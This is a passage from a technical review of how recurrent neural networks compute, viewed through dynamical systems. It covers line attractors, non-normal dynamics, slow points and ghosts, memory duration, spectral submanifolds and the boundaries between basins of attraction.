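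Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues then examined how single words affect the slowest mode. They chose 100 positive, 100 negative and 100 neutral words based on their weights in a classifier that only counts words. For each word they computed ℓ₁·KΔu, where Δu is the vector that represents the word. At fixed points all along the curve, positive and negative words gave large values of opposite sign, and neutral words gave values near zero. The right eigenvector r₁ pointed along the curve, and the curve was aligned with the output weights.

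Together, the three factors describe a counter. The selection vector converts each word into a positive or negative amount, the eigenvalue near 1 preserves the total, and the right eigenvector places the total along a direction that the output weights read out.

A counter of this kind ignores word order, so it cannot handle a phrase such as "not bad". A 2020 study by Maheswaranathan and Sussillo traced the effect of such modifier words to additional dimensions of the state. On Yelp, the gated networks beat the word-counting classifier by 1.7 to 2.5 percentage points in test accuracy. On IMDB, the classifier reached 88.5%, more than any of the networks. Counting words could therefore account for most of the networks' success, although two methods can be equally accurate without working in the same way.

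The pattern was similar in nearly all combinations of dataset and architecture. One exception was the plain network trained on Yelp, which had an unstable oscillation.

Aitken and colleagues showed that the number of slow modes depends on the task. They counted modes that last longer than a typical document and whose right eigenvectors lie within the surface of slow points. Networks that sort texts into three unrelated classes had two such modes, and networks with four classes had three. N unrelated classes require N − 1 modes, because adding the same amount to every class score does not change which score is highest. When the classes were ordered, as with ratings of one to five stars, two modes were enough.

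When there are two or more slow modes, individual eigenvectors can be misleading. If two modes both have an eigenvalue of exactly 1, every direction in the plane they span is an eigenvector, so the two that an algorithm returns are arbitrary. The plane and the total effect of an input within it are still well defined.

The linear approximation was accurate enough to identify this mechanism, but not to replace the network. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues predicted each next state by linearizing around the fixed point nearest to the current state, and the error was around 10% of the length of the state vector. This error is larger than the change being predicted if a word moves the state by less than that, as a neutral word probably does. The errors accumulated over many steps, and the linearized LSTM classified reviews much less accurately than the original. A linear model trained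 directly on the task was only about 3% worse than the LSTM, so the linearized LSTM did poorly because of errors in the approximation, not because it was linear.

### Non-normal matrices and transient growth

A matrix is normal if it has a full set of orthogonal eigenvectors, as every symmetric matrix does. If a network's Jacobian is normal, the left and right eigenvectors of each mode point in the same direction, so the network keeps exactly the part of an input that lies along its line attractor. Mante and colleagues' network discards inputs that push it far along the line, so its Jacobian must be non-normal.

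In a non-normal system, activity can grow for a while even though every mode decays, and the eigenvalues alone don't show this growth. Suppose J has the rows (0.9, 2) and (0, 0.5). Its eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.5, so every deviation eventually shrinks to zero. But the deviation (0, 1) first grows to (2, 0.5), (2.8, 0.25) and (3.02, 0.125) before it begins to shrink.

The modes show why. The right eigenvectors are (1, 0) and (−5, 1), and the starting state is a sum of two much larger vectors:

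(0, 1) = 5(1, 0) + (−5, 1)

At first the two parts nearly cancel. The (−5, 1) part halves at each step while the other loses only 10%, so they cancel less and the activity grows. The eigenvalues give how fast each part decays, but not how large the parts are or how much they cancel.

Singular values measure this growth directly. The singular value decomposition writes a matrix as J = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are orthogonal input patterns, the columns of U are the orthogonal patterns that J turns them into, and the diagonal entries of Σ, the singular values, are the factors by which their lengths change. The largest singular value of Jᵏ is therefore the greatest growth that any deviation can show after k steps:

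| Steps | 0.9ᵏ | Largest singular value of Jᵏ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 2.24 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 3.11 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1.77 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.62 |

After many steps, both columns of the matrix power shrink by 10% per step, but its largest singular value stays about 5.1 times as large as the slow mode's eigenvalue raised to the same power. This factor, which would be 1 for a normal matrix, is the product of the lengths of the slow mode's left and right eigenvectors, (1, 5) and (1, 0).

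The same factor limits how far a small error in the Jacobian can move the eigenvalue, because an error matrix E changes λ by ℓᵀEr to first order. In the example, replacing the zero in the lower left of J with 0.025 raises the larger eigenvalue from 0.9 to exactly 1, which turns a fading memory into a permanent one. An analyst therefore needs to locate the fixed points of a strongly non-normal network very precisely before classifying them.

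The Schur form of J shows where the growth comes from. It is the factorization J = QTQᵀ, where the columns of Q are orthogonal patterns of activity and T has only zeros below its diagonal. The eigenvalues lie on the diagonal of T, and each entry above it is a one-way connection from one pattern to another. (Complex eigenvalues require either complex numbers in Q and T or 2×2 blocks on the diagonal.) The two-unit matrices in this section are already in Schur form. In the last one, the second pattern drives the first with a strength of 2, and this connection causes the growth.

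An extreme case is a chain of ten units in which the first receives only outside input and each of the others copies the one before it. All ten eigenvalues are 0, so the formula for the time constant gives zero steps. Yet a pulse to the first unit travels down the chain and is still present nine steps later. If each connection instead has a weight of 2, the pulse has grown to 512 times its original size by then. This matrix has only one independent eigenvector, so the activity can't be written as a sum over modes, but the matrix still has a Schur form and singular values, as every square matrix does.

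To measure how non-normal a matrix is, an analyst can sum the squares of all the entries of T and compute the share that comes from entries above the diagonal. This share is 11% for the matrix with rows (1, 0.4) and (0, 0.5), and 79% for the matrix with rows (0.9, 2) and (0, 0.5). The individual connections are harder to interpret because they depend on the order of the eigenvalues on the diagonal.

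Singular values and the Schur form, unlike eigenvalues, depend on the scale used to measure each unit's activity. If we rescale the second unit's activity so that its values are ten times larger, the 2 in the last matrix becomes 0.2 and most of the growth disappears. This matters for LSTMs, whose state combines bounded activities with cell values that can become much larger.

Transient growth may also contribute to decisions in the brain. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted linear models to population responses from monkeys' prefrontal cortex. In one model, the recurrent dynamics changed with context and briefly amplified the inputs. In another, the inputs changed slightly between contexts. The two models fitted the responses equally well, so these data do not establish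 whether the brain relies on transient growth.

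## What do slow points that are not fixed points show?

A network can perform a task of finite length without its state coming to a complete stop. *Implementing Inductive bias for different navigation tasks through diverse RNN attractors* (2020) points out that a memory held at a fixed point lasts forever, but training tests it only for the length of a trial. If the state drifts so slowly that the output is still correct when the trial ends, slowing it further does little to reduce the training error.

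Sussillo and Barak add that noise can make a very slow point indistinguishable from a fixed point. Along a direction that neither attracts nor repels, over 100 steps, noise of 0.01 per step spreads the state by about 0.1, while a drift of 0.0001 per step moves it by only 0.01. Analysts therefore also study slow points, where q is small but not zero.

### Linearizing where the state still moves

Near any state h*, the velocity g at a small deviation δ is a sum of a constant, a linear and a quadratic term, plus smaller ones:

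g(h* + δ) = g(h*) + Aδ + ½g″(δ, δ) + …

Here A is the Jacobian of the velocity and g″ holds its second derivatives. For a linear analysis to be useful, Sussillo and Barak require the linear term to exceed both of its neighbours:

|Aδ| > |g(h*)| and |Aδ| > |½g″(δ, δ)|

The first condition sets a minimum distance from h*, because the constant term stays the same however small δ is, and the second sets a maximum, because the quadratic term grows with the square of δ. For example, if the velocity in one dimension is 0.01 − 0.5δ + δ², the linear term is the largest when |δ| is between 0.02 and 0.5. If the constant is 0.25 instead of 0.01, the minimum distance rises to 0.5, the same as the maximum, so the linear term is never the largest. At a fixed point the constant is zero, so there is no minimum distance.

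Neither condition requires h* to be a local minimum of q. The resulting approximation is dδ/dt ≈ Aδ + g(h*), where the velocity g(h*) acts like a small constant input. Sussillo and Barak found this constant negligible in practice but kept it in the equation.

For discrete time, *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* accepts any point where the leftover motion is much smaller than JΔh, the recurrent Jacobian times the deviation. This test is easier to pass because JΔh includes the part of the deviation that carries over to the next step. Suppose a mode has an eigenvalue of 0.999 and the deviation along it is 1. Then JΔh is 0.999, although the mode's decay changes the state by only 0.001. A leftover motion of 0.01 passes the test, yet it moves the state ten times as far per step as the decay does. Leaving it out still gives a good prediction of the next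 state, but a prediction over many steps has to include it as a constant term.

### A ghost in two dimensions

Sussillo and Barak illustrate slow points with this system:

dx₁/dt = x₂ − (x₁² + ¼ + a)

dx₂/dt = x₁ − x₂

Both rates are zero when x₂ = x₁ and (x₁ − ½)² = −a. For a = −0.3 there are two fixed points, an attractor at x₁ ≈ 1.05 and a saddle at x₁ ≈ −0.05. As a rises to 0, they approach each other and merge at (½, ½) in a saddle-node bifurcation. For positive a there is no fixed point.

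The speed function still has a minimum, at (½, ½ + a/2). Both rates there are −a/2, so q = a²/4. The Jacobian has the rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues 0 and −2. (Sussillo and Barak's article gives −√2 for the second one, but eigenvalues must add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, which is −2.)

Deviations along (1, −1), the direction with eigenvalue −2, shrink to 1/e of their size in half a time unit. Along (1, 1), the linear term is zero and only the slow drift remains. States from a wide area therefore converge on a narrow channel and move slowly along it. The minimum is a ghost, a slow point that remains after two fixed points merge and vanish.

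The linear approximation explains how states enter the channel but not when they leave it. The linear term Aδ is zero for a deviation along the channel, so both of Sussillo and Barak's conditions fail. The approximation predicts a constant speed, but the real state accelerates as it moves away from the ghost because of the quadratic term.

### How long a ghost delays the state

Adding the two equations removes x₂:

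d(x₁ + x₂)/dt = −[(x₁ − ½)² + a]

In the channel x₂ is close to x₁, so the sum is about 2x₁. Writing κ for (½ − x₁)/2 gives dκ/dt ≈ a/4 + κ². This is the standard equation for a ghost:

dκ/dt = r + κ²

Here r = a/4. To find the delay, rearrange the equation as dt = dκ/(r + κ²) and integrate. The time from κ₁ to κ₂ is:

t = [arctan(κ₂/√r) − arctan(κ₁/√r)]/√r

A full passage from κ = −∞ to +∞ takes π/√r. *Ghost states underlying spatial and temporal patterns* (Zheng, Beck and colleagues, 2024) also derives this result. A state that starts at the centre, κ = 0, takes half as long to reach +∞. For r = 0.0001, the two times are about 314 and 157 time units. The infinite limits have little effect on these times, because for this r the state spends half of the full passage between κ = −0.01 and 0.01, and 94% of it between −0.1 and 0.1.

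The speed at the ghost is a poor guide to the delay. The speed at the centre is 0.0001, and at that rate the state would need 1,000 time units to reach κ = 0.1, but it accelerates and gets there in 147. The delay also grows slowly as q falls. A delay ten times as long requires r to be 100 times smaller, which makes q at the centre, r²/2, 10,000 times smaller.

States also slow down near a saddle, but this delay is more sensitive to noise than the delay near a ghost. Koch, Nandan and colleagues (2023), in *Ghost channels and ghost cycles guiding long transients in dynamical systems*, simulated both cases with two variables. As they increased the noise, the time spent near the saddle fell steadily, while the time spent near the ghost stayed constant over two orders of magnitude of noise strength. A state lingers at a saddle only if it arrives very close to the attracting directions, and noise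 pushes it off them. A ghost's channel collects states from a wide area, so they don't have to arrive as precisely.

Ghosts and saddles also differ in their eigenvalues. The derivative of r + κ² is 2κ, which is negative as the state approaches the ghost and positive as it leaves, whereas the repelling eigenvalue near a saddle stays positive. Koch and Nandan (2026), in *Generalized saddle-node ghosts and their composite structures in dynamical systems*, use this difference to detect ghosts. Their algorithm finds the slowest places along a simulated path, checks that the state later leaves them, and looks for an eigenvalue that changes from negative to positive. In their tests, it found known ghosts and rejected slowdowns caused by saddles or by variables that are slow by design. They have not proved that every ghost produces this sign change, and they note that other mechanisms might also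 produce it.

### Competing definitions

Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost mechanism*, use "slow point" only for a strict local minimum of q where q is not zero. At such a minimum the gradient Aᵀg vanishes, which is the same as:

gᵀA = 0

The velocity g is therefore a left eigenvector of A with eigenvalue 0. In the two-dimensional example, g is (−a/2, −a/2) and each column of the Jacobian adds up to zero, so gᵀA = 0.

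This fact explains why the same one-variable equation describes ghosts in networks of any size. Let v be the direction of the velocity and κ the deviation measured along it. The linear term in the equation for κ is vᵀAδ, which is zero. What remains is:

dκ/dt ≈ |g| + βκ²

The coefficient β comes from the second derivatives. Multiplying κ by β gives the standard equation with r = β|g|. In the example, |g| is a/√2 and β is 1/(2√2), which again gives r = a/4. The delay depends on the curvature β as well as the speed. A strict minimum of q also requires β to be positive. If β is negative, the velocity falls to zero on both sides and the point lies between two fixed points, like the pass on the ridge of q in Sussillo and Barak's earlier example.

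For Dinc and colleagues, a ghost is a slow point that attracts from all the other directions. They found both ghosts and slow points with repelling directions in trained networks of 100 units. One network had to report which of two cues it had received, but only after a delay. For one cue, a ghost held the state back until it was time to respond. For the other, the state took a curved detour instead. The ghost in this network serves as a timer. (Ghosts also affect how networks learn.)

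Koch and Nandan write that ghosts have no generally accepted definition. Their definition requires a ghost to converge to a merger of fixed points as the system's parameters approach a critical value. It also allows ghosts that have several slow directions and ghosts that repel most nearby states.

| Source and term | Local minimum required? | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Sussillo and Barak, slow point | no | linear term exceeds constant and quadratic terms |
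| Sussillo and Barak, ghost | yes | q above the optimizer's tolerance |
| Dinc and colleagues, slow point | yes | q not zero |
| Dinc and colleagues, ghost | yes | all other directions attract |
| Zheng and colleagues, ghost state | yes, of a chosen cost function | minimum above zero, left by a merger |
| Koch and Nandan, ghost | yes, within a bounded region | every path leaves the region, and a parent merger exists |

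Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a ghost defined by a cost function is not purely a property of the system. In the two-dimensional example, measuring x₂ in units a tenth as large makes its rate count 100 times as much in q, which moves the minimum from x₂ = ½ + a/2 to about ½ + a/100. Changing the units does not move a true fixed point in this way. The shift is smaller than a/2, so it hardly matters close to the merger.

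Requiring a local minimum gives a short list of distinct points, which works well for finding ghosts. It works less well for a network that stores a graded quantity along a curve or surface, because most of the useful states are slow but are not minima.

### The moving-average network

Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 100 units on a task that requires such a surface. The network receives pulses of varying size at random times, and after each one it must output the average of the last two. It therefore has to store two numbers. When a new pulse arrives, the latest value becomes the older one, and the size of the new pulse becomes the latest. A designer might build a plane attractor for this, which is a two-dimensional surface of fixed points.

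The trained network only approximated a plane of fixed points. With the input off, its slow points (q ≤ 10⁻⁴) formed a two-dimensional sheet. At each of them, two eigenvalues were close to zero and the other 98 modes decayed quickly. The state therefore returns to the sheet soon after a pulse, and its two coordinates there can store the two numbers.

The search also found two points on the sheet that were fixed to within the optimizer's precision. One attracts along both directions of the sheet, and the second attracts along one direction and repels along the other. To see their effect, Sussillo and Barak started the network at slow points with q of at most 10⁻⁷ and ran it for 1,000 seconds, whereas a normal trial lasts about 30 seconds. The states drifted along the sheet in a pattern organized by the two fixed points.

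A q of 10⁻⁷ corresponds to a speed of about 0.00045, which moves the state 0.013 in a 30-second trial and 0.45 in 1,000 seconds. A state on the sheet therefore barely moves during a trial but drifts clearly over longer times. At the looser limit of 10⁻⁴, the state would move 0.42 within a single trial, so points near that limit are much worse at storing a value.

An analyst who kept only the two fixed points would find one attractor and one saddle, and might conclude that the network cannot remember two numbers. There are probably more fixed points, because the Poincaré–Hopf rule requires at least one more if the units are tanh units, as in Sussillo and Barak's other examples. But the missing point matters less than the sheet of slow points, which explains the network's behaviour on the task. Sussillo and Barak also tested the sheet by replacing the network with linear systems and by adding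 noise to its weights.

### Slow-point speed and the length of memory

If slow points store memories, slower ones should store them for longer. Haviv, Rivkind and Barak (2019) tested this prediction in *Understanding and Controlling Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks*. Their networks received a series of noise images with one real image among them, either a handwritten digit or a small colour photograph. After a later trigger, the network had to classify the real image into one of ten classes. Each trial lasted at most 20 steps.

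Networks trained directly on the full task learned to give no answer, so Haviv and colleagues used two curricula. One started with two classes and added more, and the other started with short delays and lengthened them. Networks from both curricula performed similarly at the trained delays. At delays longer than those used in training, accuracy fell but stayed above chance, and the networks trained with gradually longer delays did better for every combination of dataset and architecture (GRU or LSTM).

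To find the slow points, Haviv and colleagues averaged the states for each class 15 steps after the image and minimized the speed starting from that average. They held the input at the average noise image, and other constant inputs gave qualitatively similar results. Each class had its own local minimum of speed, where the network's output was the correct class. They call all of these minima slow points, including any that are true fixed points. The slower a class's point was, the more accurately the network still classified images of that class after a long delay (1,000 steps for digits and 500 for photographs). The relationship also held in a second task, in which the networks judged whether two images belonged to the same class.

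A correlation could arise because better-trained networks have both slower points and longer memories, so Haviv and colleagues changed the speed directly. They trained the networks for 5,000 more steps with a penalty on the speed at one point per class, and gave control networks the same extra training without the penalty. The penalty slowed the points and greatly improved accuracy at long delays, but hardly changed accuracy at the trained delays. Penalizing the speed at the average state of each class worked about as well as using the slow points themselves, and it did not require searching for them.

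The experiment is good evidence that low speed near these states lengthens memory. It doesn't show that speed at a single point is the only cause, because the penalty changes the weights and may also change the curvature or the size of the region that leads to each point. The technique also requires knowing in advance what the network should remember. That is the class in this task, but it is much less clear in a language task.

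### How slow is slow enough?

A common objection is that any threshold for "slow" is arbitrary. Sussillo and Barak themselves call their cutoff arbitrary, and the number of slow points in a network grows as the threshold is relaxed. The best reply is to judge slowness by the length of the task. If a trial lasts T and the stored value survives a displacement of up to D, the speed should stay below D/T, which means:

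q < ½(D/T)²

For a 30-second trial and a tolerable displacement of 0.1, the limit is about 5.6 × 10⁻⁶. The condition has to hold along the state's whole path during the trial, because a state near a ghost can start slowly and then accelerate.

Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues formalize this reasoning in *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (2024). They study slow manifolds, curves or surfaces that attract nearby states and along which the state moves slowly. They prove that the average memory error after a time t is at most t times the highest speed on the manifold. They also require the state to return to the manifold clearly faster than it moves along it, which an analyst can check in the eigenvalues.

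One of their examples has two units that inhibit each other:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + max(1 − wx₂, 0)

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + max(1 − wx₁, 0)

If w is exactly 1, every state on the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1) is fixed. If w is 0.99, only one fixed point remains, an attractor near the middle. If w is 1.01, the middle point is a saddle and there is an attractor at each end. In the last two systems, the slow eigenvalue has magnitude 0.01, so the distance from the middle changes by only about 10% over 10 time units. For a task of that length, all three systems store a graded value almost equally well, even though their fixed points are very different.

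A criterion that is too strict can also mislead. *Implementing Inductive bias for different navigation tasks through diverse RNN attractors* let the states of a trained navigation network settle for extra steps before decoding the network's position from them. After about 25 extra steps, the decoding became less accurate because the states were moving toward fixed points that had no role in the task.

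Besides the length of the task, the analyst has to consider how much displacement counts as an error, ideally by measuring when the output becomes wrong. A speed limit based on the trial is also little help in predicting what happens over longer delays. Ságodi and colleagues trained networks to track a direction for 256 steps and found that networks with similar errors at that point could have very different errors later. In the long run, the average error was roughly inversely proportional to the number of fixed points on the ring that stored the direction. Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, likewise found that networks with slow points and networks with limit cycles could behave alike during a trial but differently after it. Predicting what a network does beyond its trained delay therefore requires finding its true fixed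 points and cycles.

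## When does a local linear picture mislead?

A linearization is exact only at the state where the analyst computes the Jacobian, and its errors usually grow with distance from that state. The Hartman–Grobman theorem does not give the size of the region where the linear picture holds. In the one-unit network h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t)), the linearization at 0 doubles the state at every step, which is nearly right for states close to 0. From 0.5, it predicts 1, but the network goes to 0.762. From 0.1, it predicts 102 after ten steps, but by then the network has settled near 0.957.

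Some structures cannot exist in any linear system. If a linear update has two fixed points, every point on the line through them is also fixed, so neither is isolated. If a linear system has a closed loop, enlarging or shrinking the loop around the fixed point gives another closed loop, so no loop attracts its neighbours. A linear system also has at most one attractor, so it has no boundary between two basins.

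A linearization can still be useful far from its fixed point, as it was for the frequencies of Sussillo and Barak's sine-wave generator.

### Eigenvalues exactly on the border

The systems dx/dt = −x³, dx/dt = x³ and dx/dt = x² show why the theorem excludes border eigenvalues. All three have the same linearization at 0, dx/dt = 0, but their higher-order terms make them behave differently near that point. In the first system, 0 attracts nearby states, and in the second it repels them. In the third, it attracts states on the left and repels states on the right.

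A perfect line or ring attractor has such an eigenvalue at every point, and almost any change to the weights destroys it. Ságodi and colleagues tested this on a six-neuron model of the fly's sense of direction, whose fixed points form a hexagon. After they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights, between 2 and 12 isolated fixed points remained.

The hexagon itself survived as a closed curve. A theorem by Fenichel explains why. If states approach a curve of fixed points clearly faster than they move along it, a small change to the system leaves a nearby curve that still attracts states. A state on the new curve stays on it but may drift slowly along it. If the curve is a ring, either stable fixed points and saddles alternate along it or the state circles it slowly. An explanation based on the curve is therefore more dependable than one based on the exact fixed points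 on it.

### Spectral submanifolds

A spectral submanifold is a curve or surface attached to a fixed point, and a state that starts on it stays on it. At the fixed point it is tangent to a chosen set of eigenvectors, usually the slowest, and farther away it bends with the dynamics. Many curves or surfaces can have these properties, and the spectral submanifold is the smoothest of them. It is unique if the eigenvalues meet a non-resonance condition, which excludes certain whole-number relations among them.

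A system with two variables shows the advantage over a linearization:

dx/dt = x − x³

dy/dt = x² − 10y

The fixed points are (0, 0), (1, 0.1) and (−1, 0.1). At the origin the eigenvalues are 1 and −10, so the linearization has a state leaving along the straight line y = 0 and accelerating forever. To find the curved path y = s(x) that states really follow, we require that the motion never leaves it:

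s′(x)(x − x³) = x² − 10s(x)

Writing s as a power series and matching the coefficients gives:

s(x) = x²/12 + x⁴/84 + x⁶/336 + …

At x = 1, these three terms add up to 0.098, close to the exact value of 0.1. Motion along the curve follows dx/dt = x − x³, which has all three fixed points. In this equation, x = 0 separates the states that go to 1 from those that go to −1.

For a trained network, Marraffa and colleagues fit the polynomials to simulated paths with the program SSMLearn. It projects each state onto the chosen eigenvectors to get one or two coordinates. One polynomial then reconstructs the activity of all the units from these coordinates, and another gives the coordinates' rates of change. The method requires knowing roughly where at least one fixed point is. A large gap between the slow eigenvalues and the rest helps in choosing how many coordinates to use.

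### The decision network reanalyzed

Marraffa and colleagues applied this method to a 100-unit network trained on Mante and colleagues' task, in which a context input selects one of two sensory signals. They held the inputs constant and removed the noise.

With the sensory inputs off, they found a stable fixed point near the network's starting state. It had one slow mode. Nearby states quickly approached a curve along that mode, then moved slowly along it toward the fixed point. In their view, this curve is Mante and colleagues' line of slow points. The network also had two other stable fixed points, one for each choice, but it did not reach their basins of attraction before the stimulus.

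With the sensory inputs on, the network had two stable points, again one for each choice, and an unstable point between them with a single repelling direction. A curve through the unstable point led to both choices. The network's decision depended on which side of the unstable point its state was on when the stimulus began. The relevant signal moved the unstable point along the curve, so the starting states lay in the basin of the correct choice.

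Four saddle-node bifurcations occurred as the relevant signal increased from −0.015 to 0.020. This range includes the weakest training signals, ±0.009, for which the simple arrangement of two choices and one boundary may not hold. Because fixed points appear and vanish there, no single polynomial model covers all signals. Marraffa and colleagues used Fenichel's theorem to argue that an attracting curve nevertheless persists throughout.

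The direction of the input can be misleading on its own. Consider one variable with a constant input of 0.1:

dη/dt = η − η³ + 0.1

The system has attractors at about −0.95 and 1.05, with the boundary between their basins at −0.10. If the state starts at −0.2, the input pushes it right, but the recurrent part pulls it left more strongly, and the state ends at −0.95. In the trained network with a relevant signal of 0.036, the input's projection onto the curve pointed toward the wrong choice, but the starting states lay in the correct basin and the network chose correctly.

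### Line attractor or moving boundary?

Both accounts explain why the state hardly moves before the stimulus, why it ends at one of two choices, and how the network ignores the irrelevant signal. In Mante and colleagues' account, the selection vector is orthogonal to that signal. In the reanalysis, varying the irrelevant signal between −0.036 and 0.036 barely changed the motion along the curve, so the boundary between the choices stayed in place.

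A true line attractor and the network that Marraffa and colleagues describe would behave differently if the stimulus stopped halfway through a trial. On the line attractor, the state would stay where it was and keep the evidence gathered so far. In the network, it would drift back toward the central fixed point or on toward one of the choices. This drift may be too slow to notice in a trial of normal length, so a test would need a long pause.

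An experimenter could also place the state on the wrong side of the boundary and then apply a constant signal. A perfect accumulator would eventually reach the correct choice, but according to the reanalysis, the network would make the wrong choice however long the signal lasted.

The reanalysis describes the long-run dynamics better, but it does not refute the selection vector. SSMLearn's coordinates come from an orthogonal projection, which measures how far an input initially pushes the state along the curve. This initial push can differ greatly from the input's lasting effect. Marraffa and colleagues also found that the curve keeps nearly the same shape and direction across contexts, but this does not prevent the selection vector from rotating.

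The two methods also measure different things. With a constant signal, the position of the boundary determines the final choice. In a normal trial the signal fluctuates, and the selection vector shows how much each fluctuation contributes. The reanalysis covers only one trained network, and another network could solve the same task with different fixed points.

### Fitting errors, oscillations and the ring

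Marraffa and colleagues report two error measures for each fit. The surface error is the average distance between the simulated states and the fitted curve or surface. The path error is the reduced model's average error in reproducing whole paths, on a normalized scale.

| Network | Coordinates | Surface error | Path error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision, sensory inputs on | 1 | 0.007 | 0.03 |
| Decision, sensory inputs off | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
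| Sine-wave generator | 2 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Memory for a direction | 2 | about 0.01 | about 0.1 |

The sine-wave generator was another 100-unit network, with an unstable fixed point and a pair of complex eigenvalues as in Sussillo and Barak's version. The reduced model contained an attracting limit cycle, so it gave the size of the oscillation as well as its frequency. For a target of 1.9 Hz, the full network oscillated at 1.91 Hz and the reduced model at 1.92 Hz. The path error of 0.5 looks poor by comparison, probably because small frequency errors add up. Two oscillations that differ by 0.01 Hz are half a cycle apart after 50 seconds, even if they follow the same loop.

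The third network was the 256-unit multitask network of Driscoll and colleagues, which has to store a direction. They had described a ring of fixed points, but the reduced model has only two fixed points on the ring, one stable and one unstable. Along either arc, the state moves from the unstable point to the stable one. At the stable point, the two slowest eigenvalues are about −0.05 and −5, so the state returns to the ring about 100 times as fast as it moves along it.

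The ring can therefore hold a direction for a while, but almost every starting direction eventually leads to the same point. Not every network trained on short-term memory has this structure. Ságodi and colleagues found some trained networks with many more fixed points on the ring and others with limit cycles, so Marraffa and colleagues' suggestion that the structure is universal is too broad.

### How saddles divide the state space

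The boundary between two basins usually consists of states that converge to a saddle rather than to either attractor. All the states that converge to a saddle form its stable manifold. If the saddle has one repelling direction, this manifold has one dimension fewer than the state space and can divide it, as a wall divides a room. With two repelling directions, the manifold has two dimensions fewer than the state space and cannot divide it, just as a wire stretched across a room does not divide the room.

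*Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* (2025) examines a Hopfield network, which stores patterns as attractors. In every cross-section through a saddle with one repelling direction, the saddle lay exactly on a basin boundary.

The linearization at a saddle gives only the flat surface that touches the boundary there. This piecewise-linear network shows how the two can part:

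h₁(t+1) = 0.8h₁(t) − max(h₂(t), 0) + 1.2

h₂(t+1) = 0.8h₂(t) − 0.25 max(h₁(t), 0) + 0.45

The network has attractors at (6, −5.25) and (−5.25, 2.25) and a saddle at (1, 1) with eigenvalues 1.3 and 0.3. The saddle attracts along the direction (1, 0.5), so the boundary between the two attractors' basins is the line h₂ = 0.5h₁ + 0.5 as long as both units are on. At (0, 0.5) the line reaches the region where unit 1 is off. The boundary there is the set of states that the network maps onto the line in one step, which is h₂ ≈ 0.31h₁ + 0.5. The boundary bends again near h₁ = −1.42.

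From the starting state (−1, 0.1), the linear picture predicts that unit 2 wins, because the straight line from the saddle passes below that state, through (−1, 0). The true boundary passes above it, at about (−1, 0.19), so unit 1 wins. The state moves through (0.3, 0.53), (0.91, 0.80) and (1.13, 0.86) and ends at (6, −5.25).

### Tracing the boundary in piecewise-linear networks

*Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-based RNNs*, the 2026 paper by Eisenmann and colleagues, automates this calculation for larger networks:

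1. Find the saddles with SCYFI.
2. In the saddle's own region, use its attracting eigenvectors to build the first, flat piece of the boundary.
3. Sample points on this piece and run the network backward until they enter neighbouring regions.
4. Fit a flat or curved piece to the points in each new region.
5. Repeat from the new pieces until no new regions appear or the search reaches its limit.

Running forward from the repelling eigenvectors gives the unstable manifold, the set of states that lead away from the saddle.

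A backward step requires knowing which units were on in the previous state. The algorithm guesses this pattern, computes the previous state and checks it with a forward step. If the check fails, it tries the pattern of the state it just computed, and then patterns that differ in a few units. This procedure assumes that each state has only one predecessor, which holds if the determinants of the Jacobians in neighbouring regions have the same sign, as they do in the two-unit example (0.39 and 0.64). Eisenmann and colleagues encourage matching signs during training by penalizing negative determinants. Applying the penalty to 1% of the regions was enough to make almost the whole network reversible.

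In two dimensions, the traced boundaries agreed with those found by simulating a grid of starting states. In one example, the boundary around a fixed point's basin was the stable manifold of a saddle cycle with three or four steps, and no saddle point lay on it. A grid is impractical in higher dimensions, so Eisenmann and colleagues used a score based on how close states come to the saddle. States on a correct stable manifold should come very close to the saddle, while most random states should not. A score of 1 means the two groups are perfectly separated.

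| Network trained on | State variables | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Duffing oscillator with two attractors | 2 | 0.97 |
| Two-choice decision task | 15 | 0.95 |
| Lorenz model of convection, which is chaotic | 3 | 0.78 |
| Voltage of a cortical neuron | 25 | 0.76 |

Tracing the boundary shows how far each attractor is from it, which a list of fixed points does not. In the decision network, the two attractors were 0.34 and 0.32 from the boundary, so neither choice was much easier to disturb than the other. In the neuron model, the resting state was 1.2 from the boundary and the spiking cycle never came closer than 2.3, so starting the spiking takes a smaller push than stopping it.

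The algorithm misses any boundary that belongs to a saddle SCYFI did not find. There can also be too many regions to trace, although trained networks tend to use far fewer than the maximum. In chaotic systems, a manifold can fold into a fractal, which flat or simply curved pieces cannot represent. Tracing can still help detect chaos in these systems, because a network has chaotic dynamics if the stable and unstable manifolds of one saddle cross at a point other than the saddle itself.

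### Finding boundaries in other networks

The simplest way to locate a basin boundary in a tanh or gated network is bisection. The analyst takes two states that end at different attractors, simulates the network from the midpoint between them, and keeps the half whose ends still lead to different attractors. Twenty rounds shrink the interval to about a millionth of its original length. Each search finds only one boundary point, and simulations that start close to the boundary take longer because the state moves slowly near the saddle.

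Dabholkar and Barak (2025), in *Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions*, train a second neural network to compute a function ψ that is zero on the boundary. Along every path, ψ must grow exponentially:

dψ/dt = λψ, with λ > 0

A state close to the boundary takes a long time to reach an attractor, so ψ has to start small there, and on the boundary it is zero. For dx/dt = x − x³ and λ = 1, the exact solution is ψ = x/√|1 − x²|, which is zero only at x = 0. The equation has other solutions that are zero throughout a whole basin, so training includes a penalty that favours opposite signs of ψ on the two sides of the boundary.

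Dabholkar and Barak tested the method on a 64-unit network that stores one bit. They drew random curves between its two attractors and simulated the network from 100 points on each curve to find where it crossed the boundary between the two basins of attraction. The zeros of ψ closely matched these crossings. They then used ψ to search for the smallest push that flips the stored bit. This push was smaller than the one needed when pushing straight toward the other attractor, so measuring along the line between two memories can overestimate how hard it is to switch between them.

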